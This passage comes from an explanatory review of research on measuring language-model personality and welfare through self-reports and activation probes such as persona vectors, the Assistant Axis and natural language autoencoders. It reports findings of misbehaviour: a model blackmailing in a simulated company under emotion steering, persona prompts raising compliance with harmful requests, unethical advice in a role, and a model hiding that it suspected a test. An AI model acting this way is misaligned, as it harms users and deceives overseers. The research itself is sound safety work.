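| Interest | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
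| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The March column contains rank correlations and the other two contain values of β₂, so only the pattern is comparable. The March figures look much more like the later version's readings from after the question than its readings from before it. A software error that let part of the question into the earlier reading could explain this, as could the change of probes. Llama 8B's figures fit the software error explanation for interest (0.96 in March and 0.88 after the question in the later version) but contradict it for wellbeing (0.93 and 0.10). The later version doesn't discuss the March result, so the cause remains unknown.

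The later version deserves more weight. It covers more models and conversations, tests its probes independently, and includes comparisons missing from the first, such as questions about reply length and about the user. The first version's probes did far better than random directions, but that test was too weak, because a rating can outperform random directions by reflecting the general tone of the conversation. Still, the same research group ran similar experiments a few months apart and found near-perfect agreement in one and almost none in the other. Anyone planning to rely on either result should first run both methods on the same conversations.

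### Access to internal states and welfare ratings

Other research suggests that models have some access to what happens inside them. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed, which it sometimes did. Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can predict it, although Blandfort and Pawar found contrary results on other tasks.

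These findings are compatible with poor ratings because, as Martorell and Bianchi point out, a model can have access to some internal states without its numerical answers reflecting them. A person can notice a sudden pain and still be unable to say whether this week was a 6 or a 7. Detecting an inserted concept also requires the model only to say yes and name the concept. To give a useful rating, it has to distinguish happiness from interest and its own state from the user's, and then use the scale the same way at turn 30 as at turn 3.

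Ratings nevertheless appear in official assessments. When companies release a new model, they publish a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards include a chapter on model welfare, or whether the model might have interests of its own. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's view of its circumstances as stable and mildly positive, and refers to the sentiment the model reported.

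For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined automated interviews with linear probes for emotions such as joy and fear. *Section 5*, an online summary of the chapter on this work, reports that the model rated its sentiment as mildly negative in 43.2% of cases. In 83% of the interviews, the model warned that training might have made its self-reports unreliable. Its answers were more consistent than those of earlier Claude models, and leading questions swayed it less. A model that had learned a standard answer would be just as consistent, so this is not yet evidence that the self-reports are valid.

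Emotion probes could provide evidence of a model's state that doesn't depend on what the model writes. But according to Martorell and Bianchi, when Anthropic compared self-reports with an internal measure, it took the internal reading after the question. If a question changes the model's state, the self-report and the internal reading can agree closely without either reflecting the state before the question.

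When Anthropic's researchers introduced a question to Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model, as part of an interview by the company's model welfare team, the probe readings for joy and tranquillity rose, and those for sadness and fear fell. The demand for a digit cannot explain these shifts, because the researchers changed only the introduction. The model may have become calmer, or it may have been preparing the kind of answer it had learned to give that team. In either case, a reading taken after the introduction would make the model look happier than one taken without it.

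For a welfare interview, the remedy is to take a reading before the introduction and try several introductions. In the letter conversation, the researcher can simply wait for the woman's next message and take a reading at the token that opens the chatbot's reply, the position the study calls Next.

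## Reading personality from activations

Taking a reading at the token that opens the chatbot's reply doesn't alter the conversation. The model already computes activations for every token, and a researcher who runs the model can copy them as it works. Copying them doesn't change any tokens, so the model draws its closing line to the brother from the same probabilities whether or not anyone takes a reading. This avoids contamination, and because the researcher asks no test question, it also avoids displacement.

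The reading can be taken during the conversation or later. Anyone with the weights and the exact saved context can run the conversation through the model again and recover essentially the same activations. A reading can also be shown to the user during the chat, as one is in a public demo from Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for inspecting models.

The hard part is interpretation. A single token has thousands of activations at each layer, and none of them carries the label "warmth".

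### From contrasting instructions to a score

Martorell and Bianchi built their probes by contrasting two system prompts. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used a fuller version of the same recipe for eight traits, including empathy and formality, in a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts for each trait. One prompt for empathy asked for compassion and genuine care, and its opposite told the model to stick to facts and dismiss the person's emotions.
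2. Haiku also wrote 40 questions that give the trait a chance to show, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 2 × 5 × 40 = 400 replies per trait.
4. GPT-4.1-mini rated each reply for the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a reply to an empathetic prompt only if it scored above 50, and a reply to an unempathetic prompt only if it scored below 50.
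5. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies they had kept on each side.
6. They subtracted the unempathetic average from the empathetic one.

As a formula, the direction v is the difference of the two means:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

The score is again the projection of a later token's activations a, with one addition:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Dividing by the length stops a long v from inflating the score.

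Subtraction removes what the two sets of replies have in common. Both answer the same questions in English, so the activations for job loss and English grammar largely cancel out. Any difference between the sets stays in v. If the empathetic replies are also longer, v will partly measure length, as may have happened with Martorell and Bianchi's probe for interest.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token. Averaged over their tokens, two warm replies have activations (5, 3, 2) and (3, 5, 4), and two cool replies have (3, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1). The warm mean is (4, 4, 3) and the cool mean is (2, 2, 2). The difference between them is v = (2, 2, 1), which has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

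| Reading | Activations | a · v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warm reply | (4, 4, 3) | 19 | 6.3 |
| Average cool reply | (2, 2, 2) | 10 | 3.3 |
| Letter conversation, turn 3 | (4, 3, 1) | 15 | 5.0 |
| Letter conversation, turn 17 | (5, 2, 1) | 15 | 5.0 |
| Letter conversation, turn 30 | (3, 1, 4) | 12 | 4.0 |

By this measure, the chatbot is less warm at turn 30 than at turn 3. The activations at turn 17 differ from those at turn 3 but give the same score, because the difference is perpendicular to v. The chatbot may have become more formal or more cautious by turn 17 without changing its warmth score.

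### Placing the score between two poles

A score of 4.0 means little until the researcher knows what warm and cool replies score. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, express a reading as a share of the distance from the low pole to the high one:

c = ((a − h̄⁻) · v) / (v · v)

In the example, c is 5/9, or 0.56, at turn 3 and 2/9, or 0.22, at turn 30. Ma and colleagues then convert this share into points on an LLM judge's scale. If the judge gave the cool replies an average of 20 and the warm ones 90, turn 3 scores 20 + 0.56 × 70, or about 59, and turn 30 scores about 36.

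Ma and colleagues used this method to estimate the Big Five under a neutral prompt, and report that its scores changed much less than questionnaire scores when the wording or role-play instructions changed. This is an advantage over the inventories that Tosato and colleagues tested, but a stable score can still be wrong. For example, colder "cool" examples would move h̄⁻ further away and raise c for the same chatbot. The judge's score for the cool examples would also drop, but the two changes cancel only if judge scores and activations change in proportion. Ma and colleagues assume roughly this in their mathematical analysis. They also limit c to between 0 and 1, so a chatbot warmer than the warm examples gets the same score as those examples.

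### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave the difference-of-means recipe its best-known form in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The researcher supplies a description of a trait, and a language model writes the contrasting instructions and the questions. The paper concentrated on three undesirable traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Later work extended the list to seven traits in *Persona Matters* (2026), including apathy, humor, impoliteness and optimism, and to 53 in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026).

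In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) adopted Chen and colleagues' three ways to read activations: at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the whole prompt, and averaged over the reply. The last token of the prompt is the most useful for measuring a personality state, because by then the model has processed the whole conversation but has not yet started its reply.

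The reading is useful here only if it predicts the reply. Karny and colleagues came close to testing this. Haiku wrote 25 new system prompts per trait, five for each level from 1 to 5, and the researchers projected the activations at the last token of each prompt. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the resulting scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination.

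These figures compare the reading with the trait that the prompt requested, which may differ from the trait in the reply. A prompt that asks for great empathy is also a text about empathy, so its last token could score high for that reason even if the chatbot then answered coolly. The figures are also probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts. In the letter conversation, nobody has told the chatbot how warm to be, so the reading would have to detect a disposition that developed over thirty turns without being named.

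The same gap affects Karny and colleagues' conclusion that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. They had 80 people design an emotional-support chatbot and guess its traits, and the guesses differed from the readings on 11 of 15 traits. But they compared the guesses with the readings rather than with the chatbots' replies, so errors in the readings may explain some of the differences.

A stricter test would take the reading at the last token before a reply, sample many replies from that point, and have judges rate them without seeing the reading.

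### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers only the trait the researcher thought of. *The Assistant Axis* (ICML 2026) instead started with many characters and looked for the main way they differ.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions to ask in every role, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then gave 1,200 answers in each role. An LLM judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully took on the role, partly took it on while still calling itself an AI, or didn't take it on. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately over the full and partial answers, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

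The researchers analysed the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. For each direction, the researchers also placed the models' ordinary replies, written without a role, on a scale from 0 to 1 that spanned all the roles. On the first direction, these replies were within 0.03 of the consultant end. On each of the next nine, they were at least 0.27 from either end.

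So the largest difference between characters is how closely they resemble the ordinary assistant. The researchers therefore defined the axis directly, as another difference of means:

Assistant Axis = h̄(ordinary replies) − h̄(fully played roles)

A high projection means the model is close to its usual character, and a low one means it has moved towards the average of the other characters.

Interventions show that the direction affects behaviour. Steering models away from the assistant end made them claim a human name or an invented past more often. Activation capping, which keeps the projection from falling below its usual level, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% when users tried to elicit them by assigning a persona, and it did not lower the models' performance on four benchmarks.

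The axis is a poor measure of warmth or cheerfulness, though, because it measures distance from a model's usual character, which differs between models. Gemma's ordinary replies were closest to traits such as calm and methodical, and Llama's to traits such as patient and supportive. The chatbot helping with the letter could become much more subdued without looking any less like an assistant. Together, all the directions in this space of characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The researchers attribute the rest to the content and syntax of the replies.

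### Which conversations moved along the axis

To track position on the axis over a conversation, the researchers had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users. Each simulated user had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. The models had no system prompt. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis.

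In coding and writing conversations, the readings fell slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the other end of the scale. The pattern was the same in all three models and with all three simulated users.

The axis readings stayed stable in coding conversations, and Ding and colleagues found a change of manner after real coding sessions in most of the models they tested. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. The axis readings came from the replies about code, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model's tastes. A model can explain a bug exactly as an assistant would and still name a favourite programming language when asked. Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies and changed little in either.

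Readings tended to be low for messages that disclosed emotions, demanded that the model reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular personal voice. They tended to be high for technical questions and requests for checklists or line edits. The letter conversation contains both kinds of message, so its readings might fall when the woman describes the quarrel and recover when she asks for a shorter sentence.

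*The Assistant Axis* measures how much a model's personality reading depends on the latest user message. The researchers converted about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used these to predict the reading for the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reading, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

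That probably overstates the latest message's effect. A message about grief also shows that the conversation is therapy-like, and readings stay low throughout therapy-like conversations. The message could therefore predict the reading well even if earlier turns had caused it. The 10% figure fits this explanation because such a low figure suggests that neighbouring messages, and neighbouring readings, are alike. If successive messages were unrelated, a message that explained 65% of the reading would explain about 33% of the change, since the previous message would explain just as much.

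The control suggested earlier for behavioural tests, a new chat with only a summary of the facts, would help to separate the two influences. If the woman's request for a closing line produces the same reading there as in the full conversation, the thirty turns have added nothing to the request's own effect on this axis.

### Predicting harmful replies

The researchers also tested whether a reading predicts what the model does next. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and took a reading from each reply. They then continued each exchange separately with each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

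The model complied with the harmful requests more often when its first reply lay further from the assistant end. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52 in size, depending on the model), so the reading explained 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies. Some of the remaining variation depended on which character the model was playing. For example, an angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied more often when playing the demon.

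Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, while models far from it sometimes did, so a high reading was more informative than a low one. However, the test covers only one turn after an explicit role prompt, which was still in the context when the harmful request arrived. A chatbot that reaches the same reading over thirty turns of conversation about family trouble may behave differently.

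In one longer conversation, the reading and the behaviour recovered together. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the reading dropped as Qwen gave unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The reading returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request, about getting a fake passport, in half of the sampled replies.

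### Big Five directions and the difference between reading and steering

Frising and Balcells looked for directions that match the Big Five. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item inventory as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain each answer in character. The ratings gave each character five trait scores. They then put the explanations in the system prompt as a description of the character while the model answered ten unrelated questions.

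Instead of subtracting one group from another, they used linear regression, which can make use of intermediate scores:

sᵢ = w · aᵢ + b + ε

Here sᵢ is a trait score, aᵢ is the average activation of all characters with that score, b is a constant and ε is the error. The fitted weights w are the direction for the trait.

Each trait has ten items rated from 1 to 5, so a character can have only 41 different totals, while w has thousands of components. A regression with that many weights can fit almost any set of scores, so a good fit to these data would prove little. Frising and Balcells therefore tested the directions on new material. They told the model to answer in line with an adjective typical of one end of a trait, and projected the activations at the last token of the prompt onto the directions. The directions cleanly separated the adjectives for the two ends, especially in the middle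 and late layers.

Steering worked less well. When the model had to pick the five statements out of ten that best described it, adding the extraversion direction to its activations moved its choices from "I have little to say" towards "I am the life of the party". When the system prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength tested. Steering had little visible effect on open-ended answers, even without such a description.

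Where the activations were read also mattered. Directions from the last token separated the adjectives well but did not steer reliably, which suggests that the activations that best reveal a trait are not always the ones that control it. Directions built on the average over the whole prompt steered most reliably.

Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last token of the prompt, while *The Assistant Axis* steered at every token, so their weak steering does not show that personality directions lack influence in general. The adjective test also does not show that the reading predicts behaviour, because each prompt stated the trait outright. The reading could be detecting that the model had just received the word "talkative". Like the work of Karny and colleagues, this study lacks a comparison between the reading and replies to prompts that didn't request a particular style.

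### Descriptions in words

A projection gives one number for a trait chosen in advance. Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains one version, LatentQA. The researchers give the target model an instruction that sets a goal or persona, and record its activations. They then write questions about those activations, work out the correct answers from the instruction, and train a second model to give those answers.

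In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks, including guessing the text before or after a recorded passage. Some of the training data concerns personality, including a question about the assistant's tone and examples in which the assistant is told to act like a pirate. In the letter conversation, a researcher could ask the oracle how cheerful the chatbot is without changing the chatbot's state, because the chatbot would never process the question.

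However, the tests were about secrets and hidden misbehaviour. In one, the oracle had to name a word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is good evidence that oracles can recover information missing from the text, but it is of little help in predicting whether they would detect a chatbot becoming subdued.

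Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions altogether. One model writes a description z of the activations h, and another tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic used one to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed signs that the model suspected a test without saying so.

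Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer reading activations to asking a follow-up question. A follow-up lets the model draw conclusions from the whole transcript that it may not have drawn while replying, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. Both reasons apply to personality, although their tests covered such things as hidden goals and awareness of evaluation. They recommend using the results to compare conditions, because how often a theme appears in the descriptions does not show how strong it is in the model.

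The descriptions also contain invented claims. A description of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. "Gentle, subdued tone" at ten tokens in a row is therefore stronger evidence than a vivid claim at one.

A harder problem is that the describing model may be inferring personality from the subject of the conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that someone with only the transcript can pass the existing tests, and that describing models often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. The activations at turn 30 surely represent a family quarrel, and a describing model that associates quarrels with sadness could call the chatbot subdued on that basis alone. A fair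 test has to include a baseline given only the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has such a comparison for a different attribute, the native language of an essay's writer. A model tries to identify the language either from the essay or from descriptions of 4 to 8 of the essay's activations.

Describing a change might be more useful than describing a state. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the method to differences between activations, mainly to find what extra training had changed in a model. Within a conversation, a researcher could likewise subtract the activations at the start of reply 3 from those at the start of reply 30 and have the system describe the difference, although that difference would include any change of subject.

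Reading every token of a long conversation this way would take too much computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Thirty descriptions, one for the start of each reply, would be feasible.

### Choices that change the reading

An outsider without access to a chatbot's weights could run the transcript through an open model, but this would measure how the open model represents the text. The result would be another observer rating, with the open model as the observer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) ran 1,652 pieces of advice written by people through the open model Olmo and projected its activations onto the 275 role directions and seven trait directions. Technical advice scored towards mathematician and statistician, and gloomy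 advice towards narcissist. The paper describes these signals as exploratory.

Someone who has the weights still has to choose a layer. Karny and colleagues used the layer that best fitted their test prompts, and *The Assistant Axis* mostly used the middle one. The choice can decide the result, because an early layer may show hardly any difference between personas and the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that the two separate gradually, layer by layer, in a small Gemma model. But a later layer can also reveal less. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model with a hidden motive, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned the motive, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the habits it produced. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one with the clearest drift will find some drift by chance, so she should choose the layer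 using separate data.

The choice of tokens matters for a similar reason. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found that a component of the activations linked to agreeableness was active on words such as "empathy", while one linked to conscientiousness often peaked at the ends of clauses, so a reading from one token could detect one trait and miss the other. An average over the reply is steadier, but it includes the model's processing of words it has already written, so it partly measures the text. A reading from the reply's first token is closer to measuring a disposition, but it is more affected by irrelevant features of the latest message. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts gave stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and that scores were unreliable unless the prompt used complete, punctuated sentences.

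The direction for a trait depends on the examples used to build it. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built up to five directions for each of 388 traits, each from a different pair of characters at opposite ends of the trait. Directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. Same-trait directions are therefore related, but two researchers measuring warmth with different example characters could still disagree about a small change.

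Averaging over several pairs helps. If the pairs vary independently, the averages of two separate sets of five pairs should correlate at about 0.88 (5 × 0.595 / (1 + 4 × 0.595)). The choice of model to write the contrasting prompts seems to matter less. In *PERSONA* (2026), directions built from prompts written by several models steered Llama 3 8B about equally well.

For the letter conversation, the researcher could build two warmth directions from separate sets of examples, including replies about family letters so that the subject cancels out. If warmth drops along both directions between turns 3 and 30, the choice of examples is unlikely to have caused it. She would still need to check that a direction built from short, single replies measures the same thing after thirty turns.

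## Whether activation readings hold up late in a conversation

Researchers usually build a direction from short exchanges, but late in a conversation they apply it to activations that the model computes after reading thousands of words. If the warmth score has dropped by turn 30 of a conversation about a family quarrel, the chatbot may have become less warm, or the model may have begun to represent warmth differently.

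In the three-number example from the previous section, cool replies scored 3.3, warm ones scored 6.3, and the chatbot fell from 5.0 at turn 3 to 4.0 at turn 30. That is a loss of warmth only if cool and warm replies would still get the same scores at turn 30. They might not:

| Scale at turn 30 | Cool replies | Warm replies | Position of a 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.3 | 6.3 | About a fifth of the way from cool to warm |
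| Both a point lower | 2.3 | 5.3 | Just over halfway |
| Closer together | 3.3 | 4.7 | Halfway |
| Swapped | 6.3 | 3.3 | Over three-quarters of the way |

The 5.0 at turn 3 was just over halfway up the scale. If the whole scale has moved down by a point, the chatbot is just as warm as it was then, and if the poles have swapped, it has become warmer.

Probes can do poorly on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Changing how a probe combined its scores across tokens helped. Part of the problem was reducing a very long input to one score, which a reading of a single reply avoids.

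### How true answers came to score as false

A direction can also reverse within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with each of the two answers filled in, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". This shows how the model represents both answers, whichever it would have chosen. A logistic regression then found the direction that best separated true answers from false ones. They summarised the separation as a margin:

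margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

φ is the score along the direction, q is a question, a⁺ is its true answer, and a⁻ is its false answer. A negative margin means false answers score as more factual than true ones.

In a preliminary test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin turned negative. The direction may have tracked the expected answer, which in ordinary chats is also the true one. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day chats, so that it had to separate true from false in both.

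The researchers tested this sturdier direction on two conversations. In one, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed both to Gemma as if it had written the chatbot's replies, though it hadn't. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. For example, "No" at first scored as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but later "Yes" did. The margin for basic science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same.

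The model's own answers changed in a similar way. These are the shares it got right:

| Questions about | New chat | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakras results are the clearer ones.

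Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on the role the conversation implies. That would explain why basic facts were unaffected, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound needs air. It also fits the fall in accuracy about the model's identity after a conversation in which the chatbot called itself a god. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science-fiction stories, one about a language model becoming conscious and one about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect, although both appeared in the chat as the model's own replies.

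The margin also reversed when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself, so replaying another model's words was not the cause. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. The study covers few conversations and doesn't establish what inside the model causes the reversal.

### A changed score without a changed answer

In most of these results, the readings and the answers changed together. One exception is closer to a change in the model's internal representations alone. The researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakras questions partly recovered. The margin for basic facts unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. Someone who saw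 only the activations might have concluded that the model was becoming less reliable on basic science.

The steering results support the same conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues took the factuality readings from the answer itself, too late to influence it, so for steering they fitted a separate direction just before the answer, which predicted whether the model would say yes. Adding this direction made the model say yes more often in a new chat, but no more often after the chakras conversation. If only the model's opinions about chakras had changed, adding the direction should still have made it say yes more often. It did have that effect after the consciousness conversation, so a direction that works late in one long conversation may fail in another.

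### From facts to dispositions

A reversed factuality score is a serious problem for a lie detector, which has to recognise a false statement whatever character the model is playing. But a personality state depends on the context by definition. If the chatbot has become a character that prefers blunt replies after thirty turns, a good reading should show that preference.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether one direction in a model's activations can track preferences across personas. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from its choices how much it preferred each task, and fitted a direction that predicted those preferences from its activations. Replies to harmful requests scored 4.52 lower on this direction than replies to matching harmless requests for the ordinary assistant, but 1.15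 higher under a prompt for an evil persona. A baseline that used only another model's representation of the text still scored the harmful replies lower, so Gemma's activations contained information about the persona's preferences that the baseline missed.

The direction still predicted preferences under the evil persona, but much less accurately. Its predictions correlated with the assistant's preferences at 0.87 and with the evil persona's at only 0.24, so they explained about 75% of the variance for the assistant and 6% for the evil persona. Assuming that the evil persona shares the assistant's tastes would be worse, with a correlation of −0.15. A researcher who had checked the direction only on the ordinary assistant would greatly overestimate its accuracy after a change of character.

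Steering the model by adding this direction made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the ordinary assistant was. The direction seems to represent whatever the current character favours. A direction meant to measure warmth could have the same flaw. If the "warm" examples were also the replies that a helpful assistant would approve of, a subdued character might score high on warmth for a subdued reply, because that reply suits the character.

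Taking on a character doesn't always reverse a reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and measured how the models represented false claims those figures would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B claim the figure's identity every time, but its representations of the false claims moved only slightly towards "true". In that study, each claim was presented on its own after a description of the character, whereas in the chakras conversation the model had already argued for its claims at length in earlier messages. This may explain the difference, though no experiment has compared the two setups directly.

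Sturgeon and colleagues also found that chat formatting alone shifted the absolute scores, so they set the average false statement to 0 and the average true statement to 1 in each model. When they trained a model on harmful material until it became broadly misaligned, the truth direction changed. The old and new directions had a cosine of about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees, and the researchers fitted a new probe for the altered model. A conversation doesn't alter the weights as training does, but the remedy is still to measure both ends of the scale again under the new conditions.

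### Affective probes after the first turn

Martorell and Bianchi did something close to this for their probes of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They chose 100 turns per model from the everyday conversations and had the model rewrite its reply with an added instruction, such as to respond in the happiest way possible. They then deleted the instruction and averaged the probe score over the new reply. The wellbeing probe should score a reply rewritten to be happy above one rewritten to be sad.

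On turns 2 to 10 of ordinary conversation, the probe readings did not reverse for any state in any model, although the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant for interest in Qwen 7B. The median gap between the versions was 3.1 standard deviations for wellbeing and 6.7 for focus.

Two of them do seem to have become less sensitive. Averaged over the eight models, the gap for interest fell from 3.2 standard deviations at turn 1 to 2.4 on later turns, and the gap for impulsivity fell from 2.5 to 1.9. If the interest reading did lose sensitivity, a change in interest that moves the score by 1 point at turn 1 would move it by only about 0.75 points later. Alternatively, the models may have followed the instruction less fully later in the conversation, so that the replies themselves differed less. Independent ratings of the replies would distinguish the two explanations.

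The test also can't detect a shift of the whole scale. If happy and sad replies both score a point lower at turn 10, the gap between them stays the same. This matters because most of the drift in the probe scores came between the first two replies. The wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations from turn 1 to turn 10, but by only 0.17 from turn 2 onwards, and the fall in focus nearly disappeared when turn 1 was excluded. Only the first reply has none of the model's own words before it, and this difference could move every score regardless of mood. Comparing average scores at turns 1 and 2, separately for happy and sad replies, would show whether both had moved.

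Martorell and Bianchi also found that readings at the token that opens a reply partly predict the average reading over the reply that follows. The median correlations for the four states were between 0.32 and 0.45. But the correlation was negative for interest in Llama 1B and Gemma 12B, so researchers have to check it for each model and state.

### Whose state the reading describes

Activations along the same direction can reflect both the user and the model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) examined this with the Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B. They used a conversation in which the user gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious, and measured each participant's tokens separately. In one version, they capped the activations while the model wrote its replies, which kept it near its usual character. In the other, they applied no cap and let the model drift.

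The readings on the model's own tokens differed between the two versions as expected, but the readings on the user's tokens were almost identical. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the axis represents the user while the model processes the user's messages. The readings could also reflect the subject and wording of those messages. Either way, they don't measure the chatbot's character. If a researcher averaged the readings over all the tokens from turn 25 to turn 30, the score could fall because the woman wrote longer messages about her brother.

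A second experiment suggests that readings on the model's own earlier tokens do matter for what it does next. While writing, a model uses stored numbers that it computed for each earlier token. For the model's own past words only, Beckmann and Butlin shifted these numbers towards the assistant end of the axis by about 15%, leaving the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts before the edit and a language model in all ten afterwards. On 12 other questions, a judge's score for the drifted character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Beckmann and Butlin describe both experiments as preliminary, and each used a single conversation.

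Emotion probes raise the same question about characters who aren't taking part in the conversation. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) identified representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Martorell and Bianchi report that probes for these emotions respond to the emotions of any character in the text. A high sadness score could therefore come from the chatbot, the woman or the brother.

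The emotion representations influence behaviour. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. But Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the study found representations of emotion concepts, not the states those concepts refer to. This distinction is useful for measurement even if one disagrees about what counts as an emotion. Steering a representation of desperation can change what the model does, but that doesn't show whose desperation it represents when it activates strongly without steering.

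Restricting the reading to the chatbot's own tokens doesn't fully solve this. When the chatbot drafts "I was hurt that you never called", its tokens express the woman's hurt. In the letter conversation, the researcher should read only the passages in which the chatbot speaks to the woman directly. Even there, the probe may partly respond to her mood. The researcher can check this by changing the brother's part of the story from a quarrel to a happy reunion while keeping the wording of the chatbot's comment the same. A large change in the score would show that the probe responds to the story as well as to the chatbot's manner.

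### When the reading recovers and the manner doesn't

A reading can also distinguish a late state from an early one without measuring what causes the change in behaviour. Ding and colleagues tested this with Qwen 3 32B, which had shown a drift gap after real coding work in all 57 sessions. The model's position on the Assistant Axis was lower after a session than in an empty chat. While it wrote its answers, they added enough of the axis at layer 32 to raise its position by 0%, 50%, 100% or 150% of that difference.

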